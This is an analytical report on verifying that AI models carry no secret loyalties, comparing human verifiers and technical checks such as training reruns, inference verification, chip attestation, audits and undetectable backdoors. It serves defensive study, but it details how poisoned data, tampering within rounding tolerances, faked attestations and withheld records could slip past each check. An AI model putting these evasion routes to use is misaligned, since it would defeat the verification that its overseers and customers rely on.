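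The centre proved good at finding flaws. The oversight board thought in its *Annual Report 2016* (2016) that the arrangements had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security, but its *Annual Report 2018* (2018) gave only limited assurance. In 2018 the centre evaluated 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019). British officials did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. They may well have been right, but a deliberate flaw would be easier to hide in a product that already had hundreds of accidental ones.

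The centre had more trouble showing that it was examining the right software. Its staff read source code, which programmers write, while the networks ran binaries, the files that a computer produces from that code. To check that the two matched, the staff had to build the product themselves and get an equivalent binary. Huawei's build process made this very difficult because some of the machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, some tools could give different results from the same code, and the centre couldn't easily recreate many of the set-ups. At the end of 2018 the staff had managed a repeatable build of one product, in a version that no British operator could use. It took until 2020, ten years after the centre opened, for Huawei to provide eight builds that the centre could match, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021).

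An AI verifier would face a harder version of the same problem. It might read every file in the training data and still not know whether the weights in use came from those files. Repeating a whole training run would cost about as much as the original, and small differences in the calculations can produce different weights. The verifier would therefore need other, cheaper technical checks.

Huawei could slow the centre's work without refusing its requests outright. In 2020 it fulfilled six of nine hardware requests late and let the director's written authority to run the centre lapse in December before renewing it. A contract dispute also limited which products the government could choose for evaluation. The auditors and the board found no serious harm, but a lab under secret orders could use similar delays to keep a verifier away from one training run.

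A third government, the United States, also interfered. In 2019 it put Huawei's British business, including the centre, on a trade blacklist, which reduced the centre's productivity. Huawei and the British government had to move the centre into a new company in November 2020. When the United States tightened the sanctions, British officials advised operators to stop buying certain products because the officials might no longer be able to check them properly.

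The public also lost access to the results. The board published its 2021 report, but no new one appeared for about two years, according to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*. City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* repeats a claim by the Telegraph that then culture secretary Nadine Dorries decided not to publish. The verifier's own government had the power to stop publication, without any action by China. A foreign AI verifier would need its own right to publish, in law or in its contract with the lab.

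Huawei accepted this scrutiny because it wanted to sell to British networks. Foreign governments and banks that buy American AI models could ask for similar access, and they would have more influence if they asked together.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and a warning that changed little

Encryption software needs random numbers to make its keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approved four ways to generate these numbers, including one the NSA had promoted, called Dual_EC_DRBG.

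The method uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, and a secret number, s, that changes at every step. The software multiplies Q by s to produce its output, and multiplies P by s to get the next secret number. Normally nobody can work backwards from the output to s. But suppose the person who picked the points made sure that P = eQ and kept the number e. That person can multiply the output point, sQ, by e:

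e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP

The result gives the next secret number, which lets an attacker predict all the later output. The software leaves out a small part of each output, so the attacker first has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which is easy for a computer.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented this weakness at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They didn't accuse anyone of knowing e, and they couldn't check whether anyone did, because the standard didn't explain where Q came from. Emails made public years later show that in 2004 an engineer working on the standard told a colleague that the NSA had rejected a more open way to choose Q. The engineer added that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly.

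Shumow and Ferguson were competent and free to publish, and nobody could quietly remove them from a public debate. NIST still kept the method, and advised against it only in September 2013, after newspapers had reported on NSA documents leaked by Snowden. The security company RSA had made the method the default in a popular product and left it there until 2013.

Verifiers of AI models could end up in the same position, able to show that a lab could have hidden something but not that it did. Buyers should therefore agree beforehand how to respond to such a warning, for example by stopping use of the model for sensitive work until the lab accounts for the missing records. This would put the burden of proof on the lab, as NIST could have put it on the NSA by insisting on a new Q.

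The host state might also benefit from this, because a foreign state could take over a loyalty that the host had built into a model for itself. Something similar happened to the American company Juniper, which used Dual_EC_DRBG in its firewalls with its own value of Q. In 2012 intruders replaced that value with another, which would have let them read customers' encrypted traffic. Juniper discovered the change only in 2015.

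### What nuclear inspectors can and can't do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors into countries that might want to deceive them. Under the basic arrangement, a state declares its nuclear material, and the inspectors count it, seal it and watch it with cameras. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings near ones they had regularly visited. Since 1997, states have been able to sign an additional agreement that gives inspectors access to any building on a nuclear site, sometimes with two hours' notice.

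Inspectors with direct access can expose a false declaration. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency analysed samples from North Korea and found that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. When North Korea refused to let inspectors visit two suspected waste sites, the agency reported the country to the UN Security Council. But inspectors can't force a state to stop developing weapons. North Korea expelled them in December 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon less than four years later.

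States can also weaken inspections without ending them. They may lawfully reject individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran used this right to exclude several of the agency's most experienced enrichment experts. In July 2025, after Israeli and American air strikes, Iran suspended cooperation, and the inspectors left for several weeks. The agency publicly protested the 2023 exclusions, and the inspectors' departures from Iran and North Korea were public knowledge. An AI verifier probably couldn't stop a host state from expelling it either, but it could insist on the right to announce that it had lost access.

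Nuclear inspection is a weaker precedent for AI in two respects. First, enriching uranium takes large buildings and leaves traces that inspectors can find years later, whereas an engineer can delete 250 poisoned documents in a second. AI inspectors would therefore have to be present during training or have access to logs countersigned by outsiders. Second, the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. These countries include the United States and China, which are home to most of the leading AI labs.

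### National AI institutes

Several governments have set up institutes with the skills to examine AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test leading models, often before release, under voluntary agreements with the labs. The institutes can also ask intelligence agencies about threats that private evaluators may not know of.

If the attacker is a foreign state, the host state's institute is a natural choice to verify a lab's controls. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that teams from US intelligence agencies test the security of the labs' infrastructure, while private companies try to poison the models. These exercises would be good preparation for a Chinese attack, but if the US government were the attacker, its intelligence agencies would have learned from them which defences fail. The US institute, CAISI, is also part of the Commerce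 Department, which enforces export controls like the one that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's models in June.

American law doesn't bind the British institute, but the United States can still influence it. Britain has shared signals intelligence with the United States since the 1940s and would be reluctant to endanger that. The institute depends on American labs for access, and another order like the one in June could shut it out. It is also part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which did not comment on why the Huawei reports had stopped. If the loyalty served both governments, Britain might prefer to use it, as Switzerland did with Crypto's weak machines.

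An international network connects the institutes of Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. So far it has mainly developed common testing methods, and it has no right to inspect a lab. It could still make a finding harder to suppress if several institutes tested the same model and published separately. But allied governments consult each other, so they would probably not decide independently whether to give in to an American request for silence, any more than signers at one lab would.

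Several institutes would also make a better choice of tests more likely. Banerjee argued in 2026 that verifiers can test for loyalty to named people, because there are only about 25 high-priority principals. His list includes senior officials in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, leaders of AI companies, and officials in the United States and allied countries. CAISI might test thoroughly for loyalty to Chinese leaders but not to the American president. A French or Japanese institute would have less reason to leave the president out.

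The European Union has a stronger right of access. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to check whether the developer complies with the law or to investigate serious risks. It can appoint outside experts and fine a company that refuses. An American lab under a secret order would then have to deceive the Commission, pay the fine or leave a large market, and customers would notice if it left. But the US government has already threatened tariffs over European digital rules, and the Commission has no inspectors inside the labs.

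### Verifiers from rival states

A rival state has the strongest motive to expose a loyalty in an American model, and no reason to keep it secret. But it also has a motive to make a false accusation, so other countries would have good reason to believe a Chinese claim about an American model only if they could repeat China's test themselves.

Rivals can already examine each other's models when developers publish the weights. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that tested, among other things, how often they repeated the Chinese government's false or misleading claims. CAISI could run the models on its own computers without China's permission. Chinese institutes can't do the same with the leading American models, because the labs keep the weights secret and don't offer the models in China.

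A model's behaviour alone can sometimes expose a crude loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a widely used model that regularly looked up one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. An intelligence service would presumably hide a loyalty better.

Rivals have also admitted each other's inspectors to secret sites. Under a 1987 treaty banning certain missiles, Soviet inspectors lived near a rocket factory in Magna, Utah, and American inspectors lived near one in Votkinsk, Russia. The inspectors checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but did not enter the production halls. The arrangement outlasted the Soviet Union and ended in 2001.

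Researchers have proposed similar checks for AI. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely separate ways for states to verify an agreement on large-scale AI development. Some use security features in AI chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, such as protected whistleblowers. The researchers warned that developers had yet to build or test many of the technologies. That year the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, drafted an agreement in which the United States and China would lead a coalition to track AI chips and limit the size of training runs.

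Such agreements would mostly check how much computing power a developer uses and for what. Training a secret loyalty into a model might take only a few hundred documents in a permitted run, so inspectors could confirm that the lab had obeyed every limit and still miss it. The factory inspectors in Utah had an easier task because they knew the size of the missiles they were looking for. But an agreement would at least put foreign inspectors in place, with legal protection and a public procedure for complaints, and negotiators could then add checks on training records.

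### The host state's security objection

A host state has good reasons to keep foreigners out of its AI labs. Inspectors could steal weights or research methods, learn about classified uses of a model, or find weaknesses for a later attack. Intelligence agencies have used inspections to spy before. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspectors' equipment to listen to Iraqi military communications without telling the UN. The inspections had ended by then, but the reports supported Iraq's complaint that the inspectors were spies.

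The strength of the objection depends on what the inspectors would see. Hashes of the training records reveal almost nothing about the model. Unlimited test questions reveal more, and direct access to the weights and data reveals most of what a spy would want. But direct access is also the most useful for finding a hidden loyalty. The lab could reduce the danger by having inspectors work in a guarded room, on computers they can't connect to anything or take away. Inspectors should also be able to read the records but not change them, so they can't plant a loyalty of their own.

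Guards who search everything that leaves the room could also block an unwelcome finding. To prevent this, the lab and the inspectors could agree in advance on a few permitted statements, such as "the records are complete" or "the records are incomplete". If no statement arrived by a fixed date, outsiders would treat the model as unverified.

A guilty government would raise the same objection as an honest one, so a general refusal is weak evidence of tampering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in 100 contains a loyalty to the host state. If an honest government refuses inspectors 80% of the time and a guilty one always does, a refusal raises the chance of a loyalty from 1% to only about 1.2%. If inspectors instead normally check every model, and an honest government excludes them from 5% of models while a guilty one excludes them from 60% of those it has tampered with, an exclusion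 raises the chance to about 11%. Routine inspections would therefore make a sudden refusal much more informative, even if the inspectors never found anything.

### Checking one developer's model with another's

Customers can do some checking without entering a lab. Banerjee suggests that a government worried about one model could buy models from several companies, give them the same problem and have them check each other's work. He argues that this works because secret loyalties are uncorrelated across labs. A loyalty exists only where someone has built it in, and one principal is unlikely to get into every leading lab. Accidental misalignment could be correlated, because every lab may face the same technical difficulty and fail in the same way.

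His argument is strong against a foreign state that relies on infiltration. Suppose China had a 20% chance of corrupting each of three models, independently of the others. Its chance of corrupting all three would be 0.8%. But China needs all three only if the customer investigates every suspicious disagreement instead of following the majority. If two models can outvote the third, China needs to corrupt only two, and its chance rises to 10.4%.

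Even when the attacker is a foreign state, the models may be less independent than they seem. Labs collect much of the same public text and code, so one set of poisoned documents could affect several models. Some companies also sell post-training data to more than one lab, and a foreign agent working at such a company could tamper with the data for all its customers.

The argument is much weaker against a host state. Banerjee accepts that cross-checking fails if one actor can compromise every leading company, and the US government may be able to do this by giving the same order to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. PRISM covered nine American internet companies by 2012, although it only obtained data from them. Some labs might resist an order to build a loyalty into their models. But if every lab obeyed, the models would all favour the same principal, so they could not be relied on to flag each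 other's biased answers.

Corrupting several labs would involve more people, which would increase the risk of a leak. Cross-checking would still be useful if one company refused, or if the government thought only the most popular model was worth corrupting. Banerjee also points out that catching an attacker once can keep them from trying again, because the lab can fire them and prosecutors can charge them, but nobody can shut a host state out of its own labs this way.

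A customer who fears the American government could include a Chinese or French model in the comparison, and a lab could do the same when it reviews code. Chinese developers publish the weights of some of their best models, so the American government can't withdraw copies that people abroad already have. But a foreign model may be less capable and could miss subtle flaws that a stronger model had written into a program. Banerjee expects this problem to grow because he thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead of the others.

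Cross-checking also produces many false alarms. Suppose two honest models would disagree on 5% of questions, and a disloyal one skews one answer in 10,000. In a million comparisons, about 50,000 disagreements would be false alarms and 100 would come from skewed answers. Investigators would have to look for a pattern, such as one model repeatedly favouring the same government. They would find nothing if the model skewed its answers only in response to a trigger that never came up.

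### How the verifiers compare

The tables assume that the lab is American. In the first, the suspected attacker is the US government. The treaty inspectors are hypothetical.

| Verifier | Out of reach? | Direct access? | Competent? | Free to publish? | Hard to remove quietly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | No | Some, by agreement | Yes | No | No |
| American private evaluator | No | Good if embedded in the lab | Yes | Not under a secrecy order | No |
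| British institute | Partly | Some, by agreement | Yes | If its government allows it | Partly |
| European Commission | Mostly | Can demand it by law | With outside experts | Mostly | Yes |
| Company in a neutral country | Only with trustworthy owners | Only if the lab agrees | Varies | Unless its government objects | No |
| Chinese institute | Yes | Almost none | Yes | Yes, if China wants it to | No position to lose |
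| Treaty inspectors | Mostly, if from several countries | Depends on the treaty | After training | Through an international board | Yes |
| Other American labs' models | No | Answers only | Yes | Users can publish | Partly |
| Chinese model with public weights | Yes | Answers only | Less capable | Users can publish | Yes |

In the second table, the suspected attacker is China, acting through agents inside the lab.

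| Verifier | Out of reach? | Direct access? | Competent? | Free to publish? | Hard to remove quietly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Yes, unless infiltrated | Some, by agreement | Yes | Yes, if its government agrees | Yes |
| American private evaluator | Yes, unless infiltrated | Good if embedded in the lab | Yes | Within its contract | Mostly |
| British institute | Yes, unless infiltrated | Some, by agreement | Yes | Yes, if its government agrees | Yes |
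| European Commission | Mostly, despite trade pressure | Can demand it by law | With outside experts | Mostly | Yes |
| Company in a neutral country | Only with trustworthy owners | Only if the lab agrees | Varies | Within its contract | Partly |
| Chinese institute | No | Almost none | Yes | No | No position to lose |
| Treaty inspectors | Mostly, if China can't veto findings | Depends on the treaty | After training | Through an international board | Yes |
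| Other American labs' models | Yes, unless infiltrated too | Answers only | Yes | Users can publish | Yes |
| Chinese model with public weights | No | Answers only | Less capable | Users can publish | Yes |

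## Which technical checks work without trusting anyone inside the lab?

A foreign inspector who got into an American lab would still need evidence the lab's staff could not fake. Four technical checks might provide it: rerunning parts of the training, verifying which weights produced an answer, having chips sign a record of what they ran, and searching the finished weights for hidden aims. None requires an honest employee, but each depends on something else that a state may also be able to compromise, such as the verifier's own computers or a chip maker's secret keys.

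### Reproducible software builds

Britain's Huawei evaluators struggled to match binaries to source code because they couldn't easily repeat the builds. A build is reproducible if anyone using the same source code, tools and instructions gets an identical binary, according to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*. People in several countries can then build the program themselves and compare its hash with the published version's. If the hashes differ, somebody has altered the program or made a mistake.

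If outsiders can detect when a binary doesn't match its source code, coercing one developer achieves little. Reproducible Builds, a project that promotes such checks, warns that without them attackers may blackmail or threaten the people who release software. It cites a leaked abstract from a 2012 CIA conference, which described a modified version of Apple's programming tool that could put spyware into finished apps without the developer knowing.

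The method is now mature enough for large projects to require it. In May 2026, *bits from the release team* (Gevers, 2026) announced that Debian would hold back new packages that can't be reproduced, though Gevers expected some exceptions.

A matching binary shows only that the program came from a particular source. Rebuilding XZ Utils from the release package Jia Tan published would have reproduced the backdoor exactly. To expose it, someone would have had to start from the public source code.

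### Rerunning parts of a training run

Training resembles a software build, with data, code and starting weights going in and finished weights coming out. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, proposed that developers keep a transcript of each run, containing the data, the settings and regular copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Repeating the whole run would cost too much, so a verifier would repeat short segments:

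1. During training, the lab saves a checkpoint at the end of each segment and publishes its hash, along with a hash of the data used.
2. Once the lab can no longer change those hashes, a public source of random numbers picks the segments to check.
3. The lab gives the verifier the data and starting checkpoint for each chosen segment, and the verifier confirms that they match the hashes.
4. The verifier reruns the segment and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

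The order matters because a state that knew in advance which segments would be chosen could tamper with the others. To protect trade secrets, Shavit suggested doing the reruns on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, give a formula for how well such spot checks work. If a share s of the segments is false and the verifier reruns k of them, the chance of picking at least one false segment is:

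1 − (1 − s)^k

Suppose a run has 10,000 segments and the verifier wants a 95% chance of picking at least one tampered segment. The table assumes the verifier never picks the same segment twice, which matters when only a few have been tampered with.

| Segments with tampering | Segments to rerun |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 |
| 100 | About 300 |
| 10 | About 2,600 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

Spot checks are therefore good at exposing a largely invented transcript but bad at exposing a small addition. A state that put 250 poisoned documents into one segment would escape detection unless the verifier reran nearly every segment. If it spread them over 250 segments, about 120 reruns would probably include one of those segments, but the single poisoned document in it might change the weights too little to notice.

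Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed tests that need less computation than reruns and can be used alongside them. A model briefly fits its most recent training data especially well, so one test checks whether each checkpoint fits the data that the lab says came just before it. In their experiments with a small language model, these tests took 1.3% as much computation as the original training. They also calculated the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset, which makes it much harder to invent a second transcript that ends in the same weights. They acknowledged that their method could not yet detect inserted backdoors or small additions of data.

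#### Why reruns give slightly different results

Small additions are hard to detect because even an honest rerun rarely gives exactly the same weights. Computers round numbers after most calculations, and different chips add them in different orders. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 65,504, 0.001, −65,504 and 0.001. Nvidia's A100 chip gives the correct answer, 0.002, but its L40S gives 0. Such differences add up over a long training run. With careful settings, developers can make training repeatable on one type of machine, but usually not across different chips or software versions, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026).

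A verifier therefore has to allow for some difference between the checkpoint and the rerun, and an attacker can try to stay within that allowance. Badash and colleagues found a way to reproduce the matrix multiplications of three generations of Nvidia chips exactly on an ordinary processor. These are the main calculations in training. A verifier who distrusts Nvidia, or the government that can compel it, could use this method to check this part of the work on another company's processors.

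*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) made an entire pre-training run exactly reproducible by fixing the order of every sum, the rounding rules, the random numbers and the order of the data. Anyone can replay any of the run's roughly 81,000 steps on a single ordinary computer and compare the result with the published hash. Because the replay is exact, training on even one undisclosed document should produce a mismatch.

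No single volunteer can replay the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues want many people to check a few steps each. It would be better to assign the steps than to let volunteers pick them at random, because random picks would often repeat each other's work, and covering every step would take about 960,000 checks on average.

Exact reproducibility made training a model with only 1.6 billion parameters about five times as expensive. A leading lab is unlikely to pay that for pre-training, but it might for a short post-training run, where an insider has the best chance to add a loyalty. But post-training often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own scored attempts. Choi and colleagues warn that their protocol doesn't apply there because the data isn't known in advance. A lab could record the attempts and scores so that a verifier could replay the updates, but the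 verifier would also have to check that the scores were genuine.

#### What a successful rerun proves

An exact rerun of every step proves that the recorded data and code produced the weights. It would expose data that a state had kept out of the provenance log, even if every employee had lied about it. But it can't show that the recorded data is harmless. If the log described 250 poisoned contracts as part of an ordinary delivery, the rerun would reproduce the loyalty they had trained into the model and still confirm the record.

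These checks don't require the lab's staff to be honest, but they do require an honest verifier. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the verifier doesn't collude with the person whose training is being checked. They tested their system only on networks with up to 500,000 parameters. The checks also depend on trustworthy software. The Open-1B auditors use a proprietary library from Gensyn, the company that trained the model, and a flaw hidden in that library could affect the original run and every replay in the same way.

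### Checking which weights produced an answer

A lab could train a clean model, let inspectors examine it and then serve customers a different one. Inference verification is meant to catch this. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method based on how a language model picks each token, which is a word or part of a word. The model scores how suitable each possible token is, and a random number helps to pick one. If the verifier knows the random numbers, the choice is almost completely determined.

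The server generates an answer using agreed random numbers. The verifier feeds the question and answer into a trusted copy of the model, works out which token that copy would have chosen at each point, and compares those tokens with the server's. Over 98% of the tokens match when the server is honest, and rounding explains the rest. If the differences are larger than honest servers produce, something has changed. After checking 300 tokens, the method reliably detected a model whose weights had been compressed to save money.

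The verifier can process a finished answer all at once, which is 3 to 10 times faster than writing it, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025). A lab could therefore check a large sample of its answers. But the verifier needs the weights, the random numbers and the full input, including any instructions the lab adds to the customer's question. Without the full input, the verifier couldn't rule out that a government had secretly added an instruction to favour the government, while leaving the weights unchanged.

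Customers don't have a leading lab's weights, so to check an answer they would need a mathematical proof that reveals nothing about the weights. Such zero-knowledge proofs exist but are slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving one 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days. Newer methods check only random samples of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that one such method, which relies on statistical differences between models instead of a full proof, cut the time from minutes to milliseconds.

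Sampling works best against a company that secretly uses a cheaper model, because then nearly every part of the calculation is wrong. A state might want to change only one sentence, which is harder to detect. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) presents a system that keeps the weights and hidden instructions secret, but with its default settings a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would make each proof take between six and seven times as much work, and one changed sentence in a long answer could still go undetected.

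Anthropic's prototype, completed by October 2026, runs on the systems that serve its customers. The company first called the project "provable inference" but renamed it because it thinks there are several ways to protect the integrity of its models' output. Anthropic does not appear to have published the design or offered the check to outsiders. If only its staff can run the check, the American government could order them to report a match whether or not there was one.

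#### Why a match doesn't show that the weights are clean

Inference verification compares a model's answer with what a reference copy of the weights would produce. If a state planted a loyalty before the lab made that copy, the copy would have it too, and biased answers would match. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their scheme for detecting weight theft. It can catch a server that hides stolen weights in a model's answers, but not a model that is meant to reveal its weights.

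The check would still be very useful against attackers who modify a model after training, the threat Anthropic had in mind. A state would then have to interfere during training, where logs and reruns might reveal the tampering. Auditors could also use the check to confirm that customers are using the weights they tested.

### Hardware attestation

A chip can provide evidence of what it is running. During manufacture, the chip maker puts a secret key into each chip and signs a certificate for the chip with the company's root key. When the chip starts, it calculates a hash of the software it loads and signs the hash. An outsider checks the signature, follows the certificate back to the root key and compares the hash with the expected one. If the software also hashes the weights, the chip can provide evidence of which model it has loaded.

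Nvidia has sold AI chips with attestation since 2023, mainly so that customers can process private data on someone else's computers. Apple introduced a similar system for its cloud AI in 2024, in which an iPhone sends data to a server only after verifying that the server runs software listed in a public log. Apple lets outside researchers inspect that software, but it designs the chips and controls their keys.

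An attestation shows that a genuine chip loaded particular software but, like inference verification, it doesn't show that the weights are clean. It could still make a training log more reliable if the chips themselves signed a record of the data and code they used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that chips able to record snapshots of a model's weights were one to five years away.

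Shavit wanted inspectors to use such snapshots to find secret training. He estimated that 232 inspectors, checking about 232,000 chips a year, would have a 90% chance of detecting one very large training run anywhere in the world within a month of its end. But a state could add a loyalty to a model with a tiny fraction of that run's computing power. Detecting a run a thousandth of the size would take about a thousand times as many checks. With ten million chips in the world, inspectors would have to check each chip roughly every two weeks.

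#### Whom attestation asks people to trust

Song points out that attestation moves trust to the chip maker's root keys and firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. Nvidia, AMD and Intel are all American, and the US government could ask one of them to sign firmware that reports a false hash, much as the FBI wanted Apple to sign software that would weaken an iPhone in 2016. Every attestation from that firmware would look valid. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* mentions this danger in a footnote about chip makers who collude with the developer, and suggests it matters most when the developer is a powerful state.

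A foreign state might steal the keys instead. In 2015 The Intercept reported, based on documents from Snowden, that British and American intelligence had broken into Gemalto, a company based in the Netherlands, to steal the encryption keys of SIM cards. Gemalto said the agencies had probably attacked it but denied that they had obtained keys on a massive scale.

Someone with physical access to a server may be able to fake its attestations without the chip maker's help. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted attestation keys from modern Intel servers with equipment that cost less than $1,000, which let them fake attestations. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. A lab has unlimited access to its own servers, and a host state can demand it. Shavit thought inspectors could often find physical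 traces of tampering, but they would need to visit the data centre.

Governments already distrust each other's chips. In July 2025 Chinese officials summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. China would be unlikely to trust an attestation from an American chip that an American model was clean, and Washington would be just as unlikely to trust one from a Huawei chip. Attestation is therefore much more useful to a lab that fears Chinese infiltration than to one that fears the American government.

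### Looking for hidden aims in the model

Audits of the finished model don't depend on the lab's records. In a black-box audit, the auditors only ask the model questions and study its answers. In a white-box audit, they also examine its weights and internal calculations.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether teams could find a model's hidden aim, with and without access to its weights and training data. One group gave the model the aim of getting high scores from the automatic graders used in training, even where the graders were wrong. Four other teams were told only that something might be wrong with the model, and had three days to find out what. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

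The successful teams searched the training data, questioned the model in unusual ways and used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often interpret. Their success is encouraging, but a state that controls the lab could withhold the data or remove the revealing parts. The fourth team had neither the weights nor the data, so it is also hard to tell how much the weights alone helped.

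AI can now do some of this work. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that an AI auditor found the same model's hidden aim in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when it could combine findings from many parallel investigations. In 2026 Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues published AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, including loyalties to particular countries. Their AI auditor did best with tools that generated many varied questions. Tools for looking inside the model sometimes helped, but some that worked well on their own did not make the auditor more successful. Access to the weights therefore does not guarantee a successful audit.

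Researchers can also train a simple detector, called a probe, on a model's internal activity. In 2024 Anthropic researchers used probes to recognise when models with a known kind of backdoor were about to misbehave. It is unclear whether this would work on a model deliberately trained to avoid detection. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that audits based only on a model's answers mostly missed narrow secret loyalties, particularly when the auditors did not know whom the model served.

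If an audit finds a hidden loyalty in a model, that is strong evidence, because other people with the same weights can repeat the test. An audit that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because outsiders have to trust the auditors' skill and honesty, and the lab's claim that it handed over the right weights.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better tools will not necessarily solve this problem. In 2022 the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that some backdoors are undetectable. In their example, a bank hires another company to train a model for approving loans. The model works well, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by slightly changing the application.

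The paper's most general result covers black-box tests and holds for any model, provided that secure digital signatures exist, which most of internet security already assumes. The altered model behaves differently from the original only when the input contains something like a valid signature. A tester without the key can't forge one, so no feasible number of queries would let them find even one input on which the two models disagree.

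They also proved that some backdoors remain hidden from people who can read all the weights and the training data. This narrower result applies to certain simple networks that use many random numbers, and it assumes that particular mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. Cryptographers consider those assumptions plausible but have not proved them. Nobody has proved the same result for the large language models that labs sell, but in 2024 Andis Draguns and colleagues showed that a language model can contain a backdoor that defenders can't trigger even with full access to the weights.

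The theorem describes what a very skilled attacker can do, so it doesn't imply that every backdoor is undetectable. A state that relied on poisoned documents might leave traces that a probe could find. The theorem also covers only models that behave normally unless someone uses the key. A model that looked for ways to help its principal in every task would behave differently much more often, so auditors would have behavior they could detect.

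Reruns could block one of the attacks in the proof. In the main white-box example, the attacker uses honest data and the normal training method but dishonestly chooses the numbers that are supposed to be random. A lab could not do this if it had to calculate those numbers from a public rule, as Choi and colleagues propose, and a verifier could check that it had followed the rule.

#### Removing a backdoor without finding it

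In 2024 Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, with Jonathan Shafer and Neekon Vafa, showed that defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor they can't detect. Defenders work out the answer to a question from the model's replies to random questions, instead of asking it the original question, which might contain the trigger.

Suppose the user knows that the correct answer is always the input multiplied by some fixed number, but doesn't know the number. To find the answer for 7, the user picks a random number, say 5, and asks the model about 7 + 5 = 12 and about 5. If the model returns 36 and 15, the answer for 7 is 36 − 15 = 21. The user never sends the model the 7. In the full version of the method, each question looks random on its own, so it is very unlikely to contain the attacker's trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of random questions, the combined answer is wrong at most 2% of the time. To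 reduce the error rate, the user can repeat the process with new random numbers and take the most common answer.

The researchers proved that versions of this method work when the correct answers closely follow certain mathematical patterns, such as linear functions and polynomials. The defender doesn't need to see the weights or trust the company that trained the model. But nobody knows a comparable pattern for most of what people ask a chatbot. For example, the right advice on one contract can't be calculated from the advice on two random contracts.

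Further training doesn't reliably remove backdoors from language models either. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic found that some backdoors survived standard safety training. Training a model on examples meant to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

A customer could have another model reword each question before the suspect model sees it, which might destroy a trigger that depends on an exact phrase. Rewording would not stop a model that responds to the meaning of a question, such as whether it concerns a particular government, because the reworded question has to keep that meaning to be useful.
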